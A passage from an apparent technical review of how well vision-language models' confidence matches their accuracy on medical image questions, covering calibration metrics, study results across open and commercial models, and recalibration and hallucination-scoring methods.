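None of these measures directly answers the doctor's question of which answers to check. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does more to address it, because it is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. With ties counted as half,

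AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs.

The 62 right and 38 wrong answers form 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 52 × 10 = 520 pairs, and 52 × 28 + 10 × 10 = 1,556 pairs are tied. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (520 + 778) ÷ 2,356 = 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

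Suppose the software replaces all the model's scores with a confidence of 0.62. This equals the overall accuracy, so ECE falls to 0. But every correct answer is now tied with every incorrect one, so AUROC falls to 0.5. The last column below shows a better correction, which still gives the two groups different confidences but changes them to 0.65 and 0.50.

| Measure | Original scores | Every answer 0.62 | Scores of 0.65 and 0.50 |
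|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.306 | 0.236 | 0.232 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The scores in the middle column don't help a doctor choose which 20 answers to check. If she picks 20 at random, she will find about 7.6 wrong ones on average. The original scores are only slightly better, since the 20 low-confidence answers contain 10 wrong ones. The Brier score barely reflects this difference, because it improves sharply when the overconfidence is removed but hardly changes with the ranking.

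*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes earlier experiments on software repair in which a correction gave nearly every item the same confidence, a result close to the middle column.

ECE alone can also mislead in less extreme cases. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the models' stated confidence, then compared it with other methods on 842 text questions that every method had scored. The adjusted confidence had a better ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The adjusted scores mostly stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%, which kept ECE small but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

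### Choices that change the result

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.81 and 45 are right, while another 50 have confidence 0.89 and 40 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 are in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.09. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the ECE of a score read from the model's internal states rose from 0.034 to 0.050 when they used 15 bins instead of 10.

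*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of predictions give more accurate estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. They also make rankings of methods less sensitive to the number of bins, according to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). Reporting results for more than one binning scheme, as *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does, is a simple precaution.

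**Tied scores.** Models tend to give a few round numbers as confidence scores, so AUROC can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In the 100-answer example, it would be 0.22 if ties counted as losses and 0.88 if they counted as wins. On Slake's yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-32B's sampling-based confidence averaged 1.000, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5.

Ties also affect ACE, because the 80 answers at 0.95 have to be divided among groups. If they are divided in file order and the correct ones come first, the four groups have accuracies of 100%, 100%, 60% and 0%, and ACE rises from 0.26 to 0.30. Shuffling the tied answers several times and averaging the results avoids dependence on the file order.

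**Unreadable confidence.** Suppose the model had answered ten more questions, all wrongly, without stating a confidence the software could read. Dropping these answers leaves every figure in the example unchanged and hides ten errors. Giving them a confidence of 0 lowers ECE to 0.24 and raises AUROC to 0.64, so the model's confidence looks better because the model failed to follow the format. Neither choice is clearly right, so the tester should report the number of such answers and the rule for handling them. When comparing methods, the tester should use only questions for which every method produced a score, and report how many questions each method failed to score.

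ECE tends to be too high on small test sets, because chance differences between accuracy and confidence add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model has 80% confidence in every answer, its accuracy in a group of ten answers will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, just by chance. In a group of 100, the average difference is about 3 points.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew samples from 771 text questions. The average ECE was 0.263 for samples of 50 questions and 0.240 for samples of 500, and the standard deviation across samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 probably understates the uncertainty, because samples of 500 from 771 questions overlap heavily. Many Slake questions also share an image, which can lead to further understatement, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole images, as it does for accuracy.

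Every measure here depends on which answers count as right. Suppose exact match had wrongly rejected 12 of the high-confidence answers, such as "Right side" for "Right". Accepting them would raise accuracy to 74%, cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.14 and raise AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62, even though the model's answers and confidence hadn't changed. Token recall gives partial credit, but AUROC needs each answer to be either right or wrong.

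Using a language model to judge answers doesn't remove the problem. A human expert checked 125 verdicts from the judge that Byun and colleagues used. The judge rejected 19 of the 77 answers that the expert accepted, and accepted 6 of the 48 that the expert rejected. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the judge's usual error rate should be lower. Still, a judge that is too strict makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

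### The minimum for a calibration report

A reader needs the following to interpret a calibration result or repeat the test:

- The model version, the full prompt, the confidence method and, for sampling, the number of answers and the randomness setting. The report should also identify which answer the confidence refers to, since the most common of ten answers may differ from a single reply.
- The number of questions and images, the number of answers without a readable confidence, and the rule for handling them.
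- The scoring rule, with a human check of a sample of its verdicts.
- Accuracy and average confidence, separately for closed-ended and open-ended questions. The definition matters, because Byun and colleagues count only Slake's 355 yes/no questions as closed-ended, compared with 416 in the dataset's own labels.
- A reliability diagram with the number of answers in each group.
- ECE or ACE with the binning scheme, the Brier score, and AUROC with ties counted as half.
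- Margins of error from resampling whole images.
- The same measures for a baseline that gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions.

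## How overconfident medical models are

Almost every model researchers have tested on medical images is more confident than it is accurate. The gap depends on the model, the type of question and how the tester obtains the confidence score. Larger models, medical training and cautious prompts have not reliably closed it.

### Eight open models on three datasets

Byun and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They tested eight models from three families, ranging from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, on 2,012 pooled questions: 1,061 from Slake, 451 from VQA-RAD and 500 from VQA-Med 2019. Their main results use agreement among repeated answers as the confidence score.

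All eight models were overconfident. On the pooled questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from 19 percentage points for InternVL3-8B to 34 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate of the eight, had a gap of 30 points. The table gives the results for Slake alone.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 65.0% | 88.5% | 23.5 | 0.66 |
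| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5% | 96.2% | 28.7 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.0% | 97.3% | 24.2 | 0.57 |
| InternVL3-2B | 64.9% | 84.0% | 19.1 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.4% | 88.0% | 18.6 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-38B | 67.1% | 83.3% | 16.2 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 48.4% | 67.0% | 18.5 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 57.7% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 0.63 |

The figures in the last row call for some caution because they are consistent with the separate results for yes/no and open-ended questions only if the average leaves out about 400 of the 706 open-ended questions.

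Slake is also the easiest of the three datasets for these models. Their average accuracy fell 27 points, from 64% on Slake to 37% on VQA-Med, but their average confidence fell only 12 points, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 21 points to 36. A hospital that measured overconfidence on Slake could badly underestimate it for harder questions.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* supports the general finding with a different method. Five open models rated their confidence in their own answers to Slake questions from 0 to 100, and these ratings had an ECE of 0.301 and an AUROC of 0.632 across the five models.

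The gap was wider on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions, averaging 31 points against 16 on the pooled set and 25 against 15 on Slake. Byun and colleagues suggest this is because a choice between two answers constrains the model. The gap on yes/no questions is also limited by chance, since a model that guesses on a balanced set is right about half the time and its gap can't be much more than 50 points. A model that guesses on open-ended questions can be wrong almost every time, so its gap can be much larger.

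Strict marking could explain some of the difference, because the judge of the open-ended answers accepted 64 of them, while the human expert who checked its marking accepted 77. Raising accuracy in the same proportion would cut the average gap from 31 points to about 21. The real correction is probably smaller, because the expert saw many disputed answers, and the gap would still be wider than on yes/no questions.

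However, confidence separated right from wrong answers better on open-ended questions than on closed-ended ones, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.61. A doctor should trust the confidence score itself less on open-ended questions, but it is more useful there for deciding which answers to check first.

### Whether larger models are better calibrated

Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The larger model's calibration error was lower in eight and higher in seven. Five of the 15 comparisons combine both question types, so they partly repeat the other ten.

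Some of the increases may have little to do with size. InternVL3-38B got 17.4% of VQA-Med's open-ended questions right, compared with 41.7% for the 8B version, and the overall figures for LLaVA-NeXT-34B seem to omit many questions. I think these results show no reliable benefit from size, but they aren't evidence that larger models are worse.

The pattern is clearer for AUROC, which fell on Slake at every step to a larger model, as the table shows. For Qwen3-VL, a likely reason is that the larger versions give the same answer nearly every time, whether it is right or wrong, so agreement between answers does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

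Model size seems to help calibration more when the model states its confidence. With the basic prompt, moving to a larger model reduced calibration error in eight of ten comparisons, counting yes/no and open-ended questions separately. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* also found that larger models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series were better calibrated on medical questions. But Qwen3-VL-32B's stated confidence still had a calibration error of 0.32 on open-ended questions.

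A more accurate model can also be more confident in its mistakes. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, asked six open models multiple-choice questions about brain MRI slices. Google's Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate, at 67.0%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 96.8%, the highest of the six. It made fewer confident mistakes than the other models because it made fewer mistakes overall. The confidence figure would have given a doctor looking at one of its wrong answers almost no warning.

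### LLaVA-Med and a second model as assessor

Byun and colleagues tested only general-purpose models. The main evidence on LLaVA-Med comes from a study that Du and colleagues presented at a medical imaging conference in 2025. They asked four models to state their confidence in their answers to 1,179 closed-ended questions from Slake, VQA-RAD and an earlier VQA-Med competition.

LLaVA-Med v1.5 did worst. Its ECE on Slake was 0.457, which means its stated confidence was far from its accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.494, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

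Byun and colleagues also asked another of the models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, for its confidence on Slake, and their result was close to that of Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.370 on closed-ended questions, and Byun and colleagues measured 0.377 on yes/no questions. When Byun and colleagues instead used agreement among repeated answers, the same model's ECE was 0.132. A published calibration figure therefore depends on both the model and the method used to obtain its confidence, and changing the method can change the figure almost threefold.

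Du and colleagues tried to improve the stated confidence by questioning the model, an idea they took from criminal interrogation. In their example, a model is confident that a chest CT scan shows a liver. The version they used for their main results has three steps:

1. The model gives an answer and a confidence figure, after a warning that it will be punished for a confident wrong answer.
2. A second message challenges the answer, and the model replies.
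3. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the reply. It then sets a new confidence figure and explains it.

The table shows averages over the three datasets. The first ECE for Molmo-7B is recalculated from the separate results, because the published average of 0.277 doesn't match them.

| Model | Medical training | ECE, asked directly | ECE, after questioning | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, after questioning |
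|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | Yes | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.495 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | No | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Molmo-7B | No | 0.274 | 0.198 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Yes | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.593 |

The challenge seems to matter more than the threat of punishment. Removing the threat barely changed average ECE, which was 0.271 for LLaVA-Med and 0.179 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B without it.

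The fall in ECE is large, but most of it probably comes from lowering the model's confidence on all its answers. The assessor reads only text, so it can judge how plausible an answer sounds and whether the model backed down when challenged, but it can't check whether there is a liver in the scan. These signals turned out to be weak evidence, since LLaVA-Med's AUROC rose only from 0.495 to 0.551. On Slake, AUROC fell for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Molmo-7B.

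Du and colleagues don't compare their method with a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, so it is hard to tell how much the questioning adds.

### Whether medical training harms calibration

Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may impair calibration, because LLaVA-Med did worse than the general-purpose models. But MedVLM-R1 is also a medical model, and it had the lowest average ECE of the four when asked directly, so the comparison can't show that medical training caused LLaVA-Med's worse calibration.

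LLaVA-Med's low accuracy is another possible explanation for its high ECE. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is consistently overconfident with an ECE of 0.443 can be right at most 55.7% of the time, which is close to chance on yes/no questions. Any model with near-chance accuracy and constantly high confidence will have a high ECE, whatever its training.

The four models were also trained in different ways. MedVLM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues warn that this method may push stated confidence towards 0 or 100% if it trains answers and confidence together.

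A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it came from. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues did this for MedGemma-4B and Gemma-3-4B:

| | Gemma-3-4B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| ECE | 0.404 | 0.381 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Share of answers that were wrong with at least 80% confidence | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Medical training made MedGemma slightly more accurate, which improved its ECE, but also slightly more confident in its mistakes. It was better than Gemma at detecting tumours, but much worse at telling brain scans from other images. These results cover only one pair of models and one type of scan. Google also trained MedGemma's image encoder further on medical images, so the changes can't be traced to the language model alone.

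In the study by Senoglu and colleagues, MedGemma-4B was better calibrated than the general-purpose Qwen2-VL-7B before any correction, with an average ECE of 0.416 against 0.558. The models come from different families, so this is weak evidence that medical training improves calibration, but it counts against the idea that such training always harms it.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two medical models, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model that both started from. It measures how well the models detect each finding. Also asking all three for their confidence on the same images would show much more directly how medical fine-tuning affects calibration.

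### Whether a better prompt helps

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, because it requires neither training nor labelled examples. Byun and colleagues tried several prompts on all eight models. The table gives the average ACE of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, calculated from each model's separate results. A lower ACE is better.

| How the tester obtained confidence | Yes/no questions | Open-ended questions |
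|---|---|---|
| Answer with stated confidence | 0.242 | 0.418 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 0.268 | 0.403 |
| The same, with a warning of punishment | 0.242 | 0.434 |
| Three guesses with a probability for each | 0.286 | 0.359 |
| Confidence in a second message | 0.254 | 0.794 |
| Confidence as a phrase | 0.382 | 0.404 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.177 | 0.295 |
| The same, with reasoning before each answer | 0.198 | 0.293 |

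When models are asked to state their confidence, no prompt works better than the basic one on yes/no questions, and even the best prompt has an error of 0.359 on open-ended questions. Estimating confidence from the agreement among repeated answers works better on both types.

The effect of step-by-step reasoning varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On open-ended questions, reasoning before each of the repeated answers cut Qwen3-VL-32B's calibration error from 0.349 to 0.215 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.77. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the same change increased the error from 0.256 to 0.363. Reasoning is therefore not a general solution, but Qwen3-VL users may find the extra computation worthwhile.

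Warning the models of a penalty made calibration on open-ended questions worse for all eight, though for some the change was tiny. In the study by Du and colleagues, the warning slightly reduced LLaVA-Med's average ECE, from 0.443 to 0.425, and raised it for the other three models. A threat in a prompt has no actual consequence for the model, so there is little reason to expect it to improve its confidence estimate.

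Asking for three ranked guesses cut InternVL3-8B's error on open-ended questions from 0.352 to 0.149 but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.363 to 0.420. On yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC fell to 0.396, meaning that its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. The request for three guesses may have caused this, since a yes/no question has only two possible answers.

Du and colleagues found the same inconsistency with ranked guesses. MedVLM-R1's average ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.196, while Molmo-7B's rose from 0.274 to 0.397. LLaVA-Med's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on all three datasets, as it would be if the model had given every answer the same confidence.

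The very high error for the second-message prompt may come from the answers themselves. Two of the three models got none of VQA-Med's open-ended questions right with this prompt. The prompt's first message doesn't ask for a short answer, so the judge may have marked long replies wrong even when they contained the right answer.

A hospital could test a few prompts on its own model and keep the best, but it shouldn't assume that a prompt will work because it worked for another model. Byun and colleagues found that using labelled examples to adjust the confidence scores afterwards reduced calibration error far more than any of these prompts.

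### Training a model to state its confidence

Senoglu and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B to make each model's stated confidence match how often it was right. They trained the models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, a large collection of medical images and questions.

Each question had four versions, which combined either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. If the model is right eight times out of ten with the real image and three times with the black one, training moves its confidence towards 80% in the first case and 30% in the second.

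The training combines four goals:

- Confidence should be close to the measured share of right answers.
- Confidence should stay near 50% unless there is evidence to move it, because models otherwise drift to the extremes.
- When the image or the options change, confidence should change by as much as accuracy does.
- The model's answers should stay much as they were before the training.

The third goal connects confidence to the image. Removing it lowered MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA from 0.926 to 0.736. Removing the fourth goal lowered the model's accuracy by 11 to 15 points on two datasets not used in training.

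The table compares the method with two prompting methods, with results averaged over OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions. SteerConf puts the same question to a model in several prompts that call for different degrees of caution, then combines the replies.

| Method | MedGemma ECE | MedGemma AUROC | Qwen2-VL ECE | Qwen2-VL AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.416 | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.528 |
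| Two ranked guesses, asked five times | 0.553 | 0.520 | 0.377 | 0.592 |
| SteerConf | 0.280 | 0.603 | 0.211 | 0.639 |
| Fine-tuning for confidence | 0.155 | 0.693 | 0.169 | 0.691 |

The success of fine-tuning is compatible with Byun and colleagues' finding that no prompt helps consistently, because fine-tuning changes the model rather than the prompt. The ranked guesses support that finding, since they helped Qwen2-VL but harmed MedGemma.

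SteerConf, which Byun and colleagues didn't test, is a partial exception. It reduced ECE for both models on all three datasets, so combining several prompts may improve calibration where a single prompt doesn't. But its confidence scores hardly changed when the questions became harder, and its ECE on MedXpertQA was still 0.487 for MedGemma and 0.351 for Qwen2-VL.

Fine-tuning also had limits on MedXpertQA, where the models answered only about 20% of the questions correctly and AUROC stayed near 0.5 with every method. In a simulation with a confidence cutoff, the fine-tuned MedGemma gave 25 wrong recommendations per 100 patients on these questions, down from 76 before fine-tuning. This reduced harm, but because AUROC was near chance, the reduction probably came from making fewer recommendations rather than from choosing better ones.

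The experiments covered only small models and multiple-choice questions, and none used Slake. Slake's open-ended questions would be a harder test, because the model has to produce the answer itself and a correct answer can take several forms.

### Closed commercial models

The confidence that older closed models stated was often useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three of these models on children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong.

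Some later results are little better. *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* found that GPT-4.1 averaged 91.1% confidence but 36.2% accuracy on X-rays of bone tumours. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested whether models could spot a type of heart attack from heart tracings. Gemini averaged 93.9% confidence when right and 92.7% when wrong. ChatGPT was less confident, but its averages were also close, at 75.1% and 72.7%.

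In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on 78 cases photographed by patients. The models were overconfident, and their confidence was at best weakly related to how difficult a case was. The reference diagnoses came from dermatologists who often disagreed with one another, so some of the apparent overconfidence may reflect uncertainty about the correct diagnosis. Gemini matched the consensus diagnosis about as often as an individual dermatologist did.

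Closed models can differ widely in calibration on the same images. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) asked models three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays and measured an ECE of 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini figure is surprisingly good given that about 71% of its responses invented or missed a finding. If those responses all counted as wrong, an ECE of 0.113 would require an average confidence of about 40% or less. The calibration figures may cover only some of the responses or use a different definition of a right answer.

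The newest closed models with calibration results in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* tested them on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude had an ECE of 0.251 and Gemini 0.083, but their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. Claude's Brier score suggests its confidence was mostly too low, since overconfidence of 25 points would almost certainly have produced a worse score. If so, a doctor using Claude would have checked more correct answers than necessary, which wastes time but is safer than trusting wrong ones.

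None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5, and none measured a closed model's calibration on Slake. Closed models differ so much from one another that results for earlier versions are a poor guide to newer ones. A hospital that wants to rely on a newer model's confidence would have to measure that model's calibration on its own images.

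## Correcting confidence and adding evidence from the image

A hospital that has measured its model's overconfidence can use the same labelled questions to correct it. The correction takes little computation and works well on average, but it doesn't help a doctor choose which answers to check. Choosing those answers requires new evidence, which researchers have looked for in the image and in the model's internal states.

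### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts each raw confidence score using a function fitted on questions with known answers, without changing the model or its answers. In the earlier test of 100 answers, the function should turn a score of 0.95 into 0.65 and a score of 0.60 into 0.50.

Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and d:

corrected confidence = σ(a × raw confidence + d), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

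Software chooses the values of a and d that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. In the example, a is 1.77 and d is −1.06. A raw score of 0.95 becomes σ(1.77 × 0.95 − 1.06) = σ(0.62) = 0.65, and a raw score of 0.60 becomes σ(0) = 0.50.

Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, T. In its original form, it divides a network's score for every possible answer by T before converting the scores to probabilities. For a single confidence figure, the equivalent is

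corrected confidence = σ(ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ T),

where c is the raw confidence. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The best T in the example is about 4.8, which turns 0.95 into 0.65 and 0.60 into 0.52.

Temperature scaling keeps any score above 0.5 above 0.5, whatever the value of the temperature T. It therefore can't fix a model that is 90% confident in a group of answers but gets only 40% of them right, which is realistic for hard open-ended questions. It also can't lower a confidence of exactly 100%, so software has to replace that figure with something like 99% first.

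Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It looks for the function f that minimises

Σ (f(raw confidence) − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f may never fall as raw confidence rises. Suppose a model gives 20 answers each at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and gets 60%, 50% and 70% of them right. The accuracy dips in the middle, so isotonic regression merges the two lower groups and gives both a confidence of 0.55. The top group gets 0.70.

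Histogram binning, a simpler method, sets each group's confidence to its accuracy, so the three groups get 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. The middle group then ranks below the bottom one, but with 20 answers this may only be chance.

Byun and colleagues divided their questions into five parts and always tested a correction on questions they hadn't used to fit it. The table gives their results for stated confidence, averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

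| | ECE, yes/no | ECE, open-ended | ACE, yes/no | ACE, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.243 | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Platt scaling | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

Platt scaling cut the ECE on open-ended questions by 90%. The best prompt, which asks for three guesses, only brought it down to 0.356.

The remaining ACE of about 0.10 is higher than the ECE, but much of it is probably noise. Each part had about 134 yes/no questions and 268 open-ended ones. If ACE divides them into ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.08 or 0.09 by chance.

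The correction doesn't need many labelled answers. Byun and colleagues repeated the fitting with samples of different sizes and found that results mostly settled at 100 to 200 labelled answers. They fitted yes/no and open-ended questions separately, so a hospital that wants both would need that many of each. Even with 200 labelled answers, if the model gets 60% right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 7 percentage points either way, and the corrected confidence can be off by as much.

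### Why recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a right answer has a raw score of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8. A correction that always rises with the raw score still gives the right answer the higher score. It also preserves the order of every other pair, including those where the wrong answer scored higher, so AUROC stays the same.

This applies to temperature scaling, and to Platt scaling whenever a is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties. Histogram binning can reverse the order of some answers, and in one case it lowered AUROC from 0.600 to 0.569.

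Byun and colleagues report an extreme case in which Qwen3-VL-32B had 100% sampling-based confidence in every answer to Slake's 355 yes/no questions but got 285 of them (80.3%) right. Platt scaling changed every score to about 80%. ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.000, but AUROC stayed at 0.5.

The ECE of 0 is also slightly optimistic. ECE can be 0 in all five parts only if the model got exactly 57 of 71 questions right in each, so the researchers almost certainly balanced the parts by the number of right answers. On 71 new questions, chance would typically leave a gap of about four percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

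When a system handles a mix of questions, a simple way around the limit is to correct confidence separately for each question type. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to both a yes/no answer and an open-ended one, but at that confidence yes/no answers are right 75% of the time and open-ended answers only 50%. Separate corrections give the two answers different scores, which moves the open-ended one nearer the top of the doctor's list. AUROC over the whole mix can then improve, although it stays the same within each type.

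### Adding a hallucination score

To improve the ranking within a question type, Byun and colleagues added a second measurement, a score called VASE (vision-amplified semantic entropy). Their version works as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times with the original image.
2. It answers ten more times with a slightly altered image that still shows the same medical content.
3. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates each group's share, separately for the two images.
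4. It combines the two sets of shares in a way that emphasises the difference between them, and calculates the entropy of the result.

A high VASE score is meant to indicate a hallucination, an answer that the image doesn't support. The original code isn't public, so the researchers used another team's reconstruction.

Their method, hallucination-aware calibration, extends Platt scaling to two inputs:

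corrected confidence = σ(a × c + b × h + d),

where c is the raw confidence and h is the VASE score. In all 160 of their fits, a was at least 0 and b was at most 0, so higher raw confidence never lowered the result and a higher VASE score never raised it.

For Qwen3-VL-8B's sampling-based confidence on open-ended questions, the average fitted values were a = 3.34, b = −0.94 and d = −2.37. If one answer has a raw confidence of 0.95 and a VASE score of 1.0, and another has 0.85 and 0.2, their corrected scores are σ(−0.14) = 0.47 and σ(0.28) = 0.57. The correction reverses the ranking of the two answers, which Platt scaling alone cannot do.

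The researchers also tried multiplying the raw confidence by a factor that shrinks as the VASE score rises. The results were much the same.

Across the eight models and both kinds of confidence, the two-input formula raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The average gain was 7.3 points on open-ended questions, and 10.1 points on those questions with stated confidence. The table gives AUROC only for Slake's open-ended questions, where the gains were smaller.

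| Model | Stated confidence | Stated, with VASE | Agreement among 20 answers | Agreement, with VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.603 | 0.672 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.685 | 0.742 | 0.609 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.724 | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.613 | 0.684 | 0.732 | 0.744 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.598 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.763 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.655 | 0.685 | 0.673 | 0.694 |
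| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.618 | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.733 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.608 | 0.688 | 0.659 | 0.655 |
| **Average** | **0.638** | **0.703** | **0.679** | **0.717** |

Much of the gain for stated confidence probably comes from simply repeating the question. VASE takes 20 runs, and for four of the eight models, plain agreement among 20 answers does better than stated confidence with VASE. The altered images also seem to help, because replacing VASE with ordinary semantic entropy, which uses only the original image, lowered the AUROC. They help most with the two larger Qwen models, whose repeated answers nearly always agree.

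The gains were inconsistent on yes/no questions, and AUROC fell slightly for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence. VASE correlates only weakly with whether a yes/no answer is right (about −0.2, compared with almost −0.5 on open-ended questions).

For yes/no questions, Byun and colleagues therefore used the gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead. This raised AUROC from 0.639 with VASE to 0.789 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 0.677 to 0.740 for InternVL3-8B, but made almost no difference for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Computing the gap takes no extra model runs, but it requires access to token probabilities. The gap also still measures the model's own certainty and adds no new evidence from the image.

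On Slake's open-ended questions, the two-input formula calibrated Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence worse than Platt scaling by ECE (0.093 against 0.056) but slightly better by ACE (0.111 against 0.128). Both methods greatly improved on the raw ECE of 0.299. One likely reason for the two-input formula's higher ECE is that its scores are spread over more bins, with fewer answers in each, so chance differences add up.

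VASE adds about 160 output tokens to each open-ended question and about 50 to each yes/no question.

A more serious limitation is that VASE, like semantic entropy, can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that answers "pneumonia" whatever the scan shows would get the best possible VASE score. Catching that mistake requires a check that doesn't rely on variation in the model's answers.

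### Checking LLaVA-Med's answers with a second model

Padhi and colleagues tried such a check on LLaVA-Med v1.5, which they had found consistently wrong in 25 of 75 Slake cases. In one example, it kept giving an incorrect answer about a brain MRI. BiomedParse, a separate model that outlines structures in medical images, looked for "lung & spinal cord" in the MRI and returned zero confidence. Given a chest X-ray, it drew a box around the lung with 100% confidence.

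The idea is that a second model, which the researchers call a grounding model, can check whether the image supports an answer. For the main Slake experiment, they used three:

- BiomedCLIP scores how well a piece of text matches a medical image.
- Llama 3.2 Vision, a general-purpose model, replies "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" when asked whether a statement fits the image. "Yes" counts as 1 and the other replies as 0.
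- A small version of Qwen2-VL with medical training does the same.

LLaVA-Med answered each question 20 times. The researchers calculated agreement among the answers in four ways, including lexical similarity and semantic entropy, and averaged the grounding model's score over the answers. They then combined the two:

confidence = agreement × (grounding score)^(1/T) + C.

They chose T and C using 20% of Slake's English test questions, about 212, and tested the formula on the other 80%. They repeated this with five random splits. For comparison, they also corrected the agreement scores alone by raising them to the power 1/T, without C. The table gives the ECE of each version.

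| Agreement measure | Raw | Corrected without grounding | With BiomedCLIP | With Llama 3.2 Vision | With medical Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.426 | 0.201 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.132 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.390 | 0.215 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.217 |
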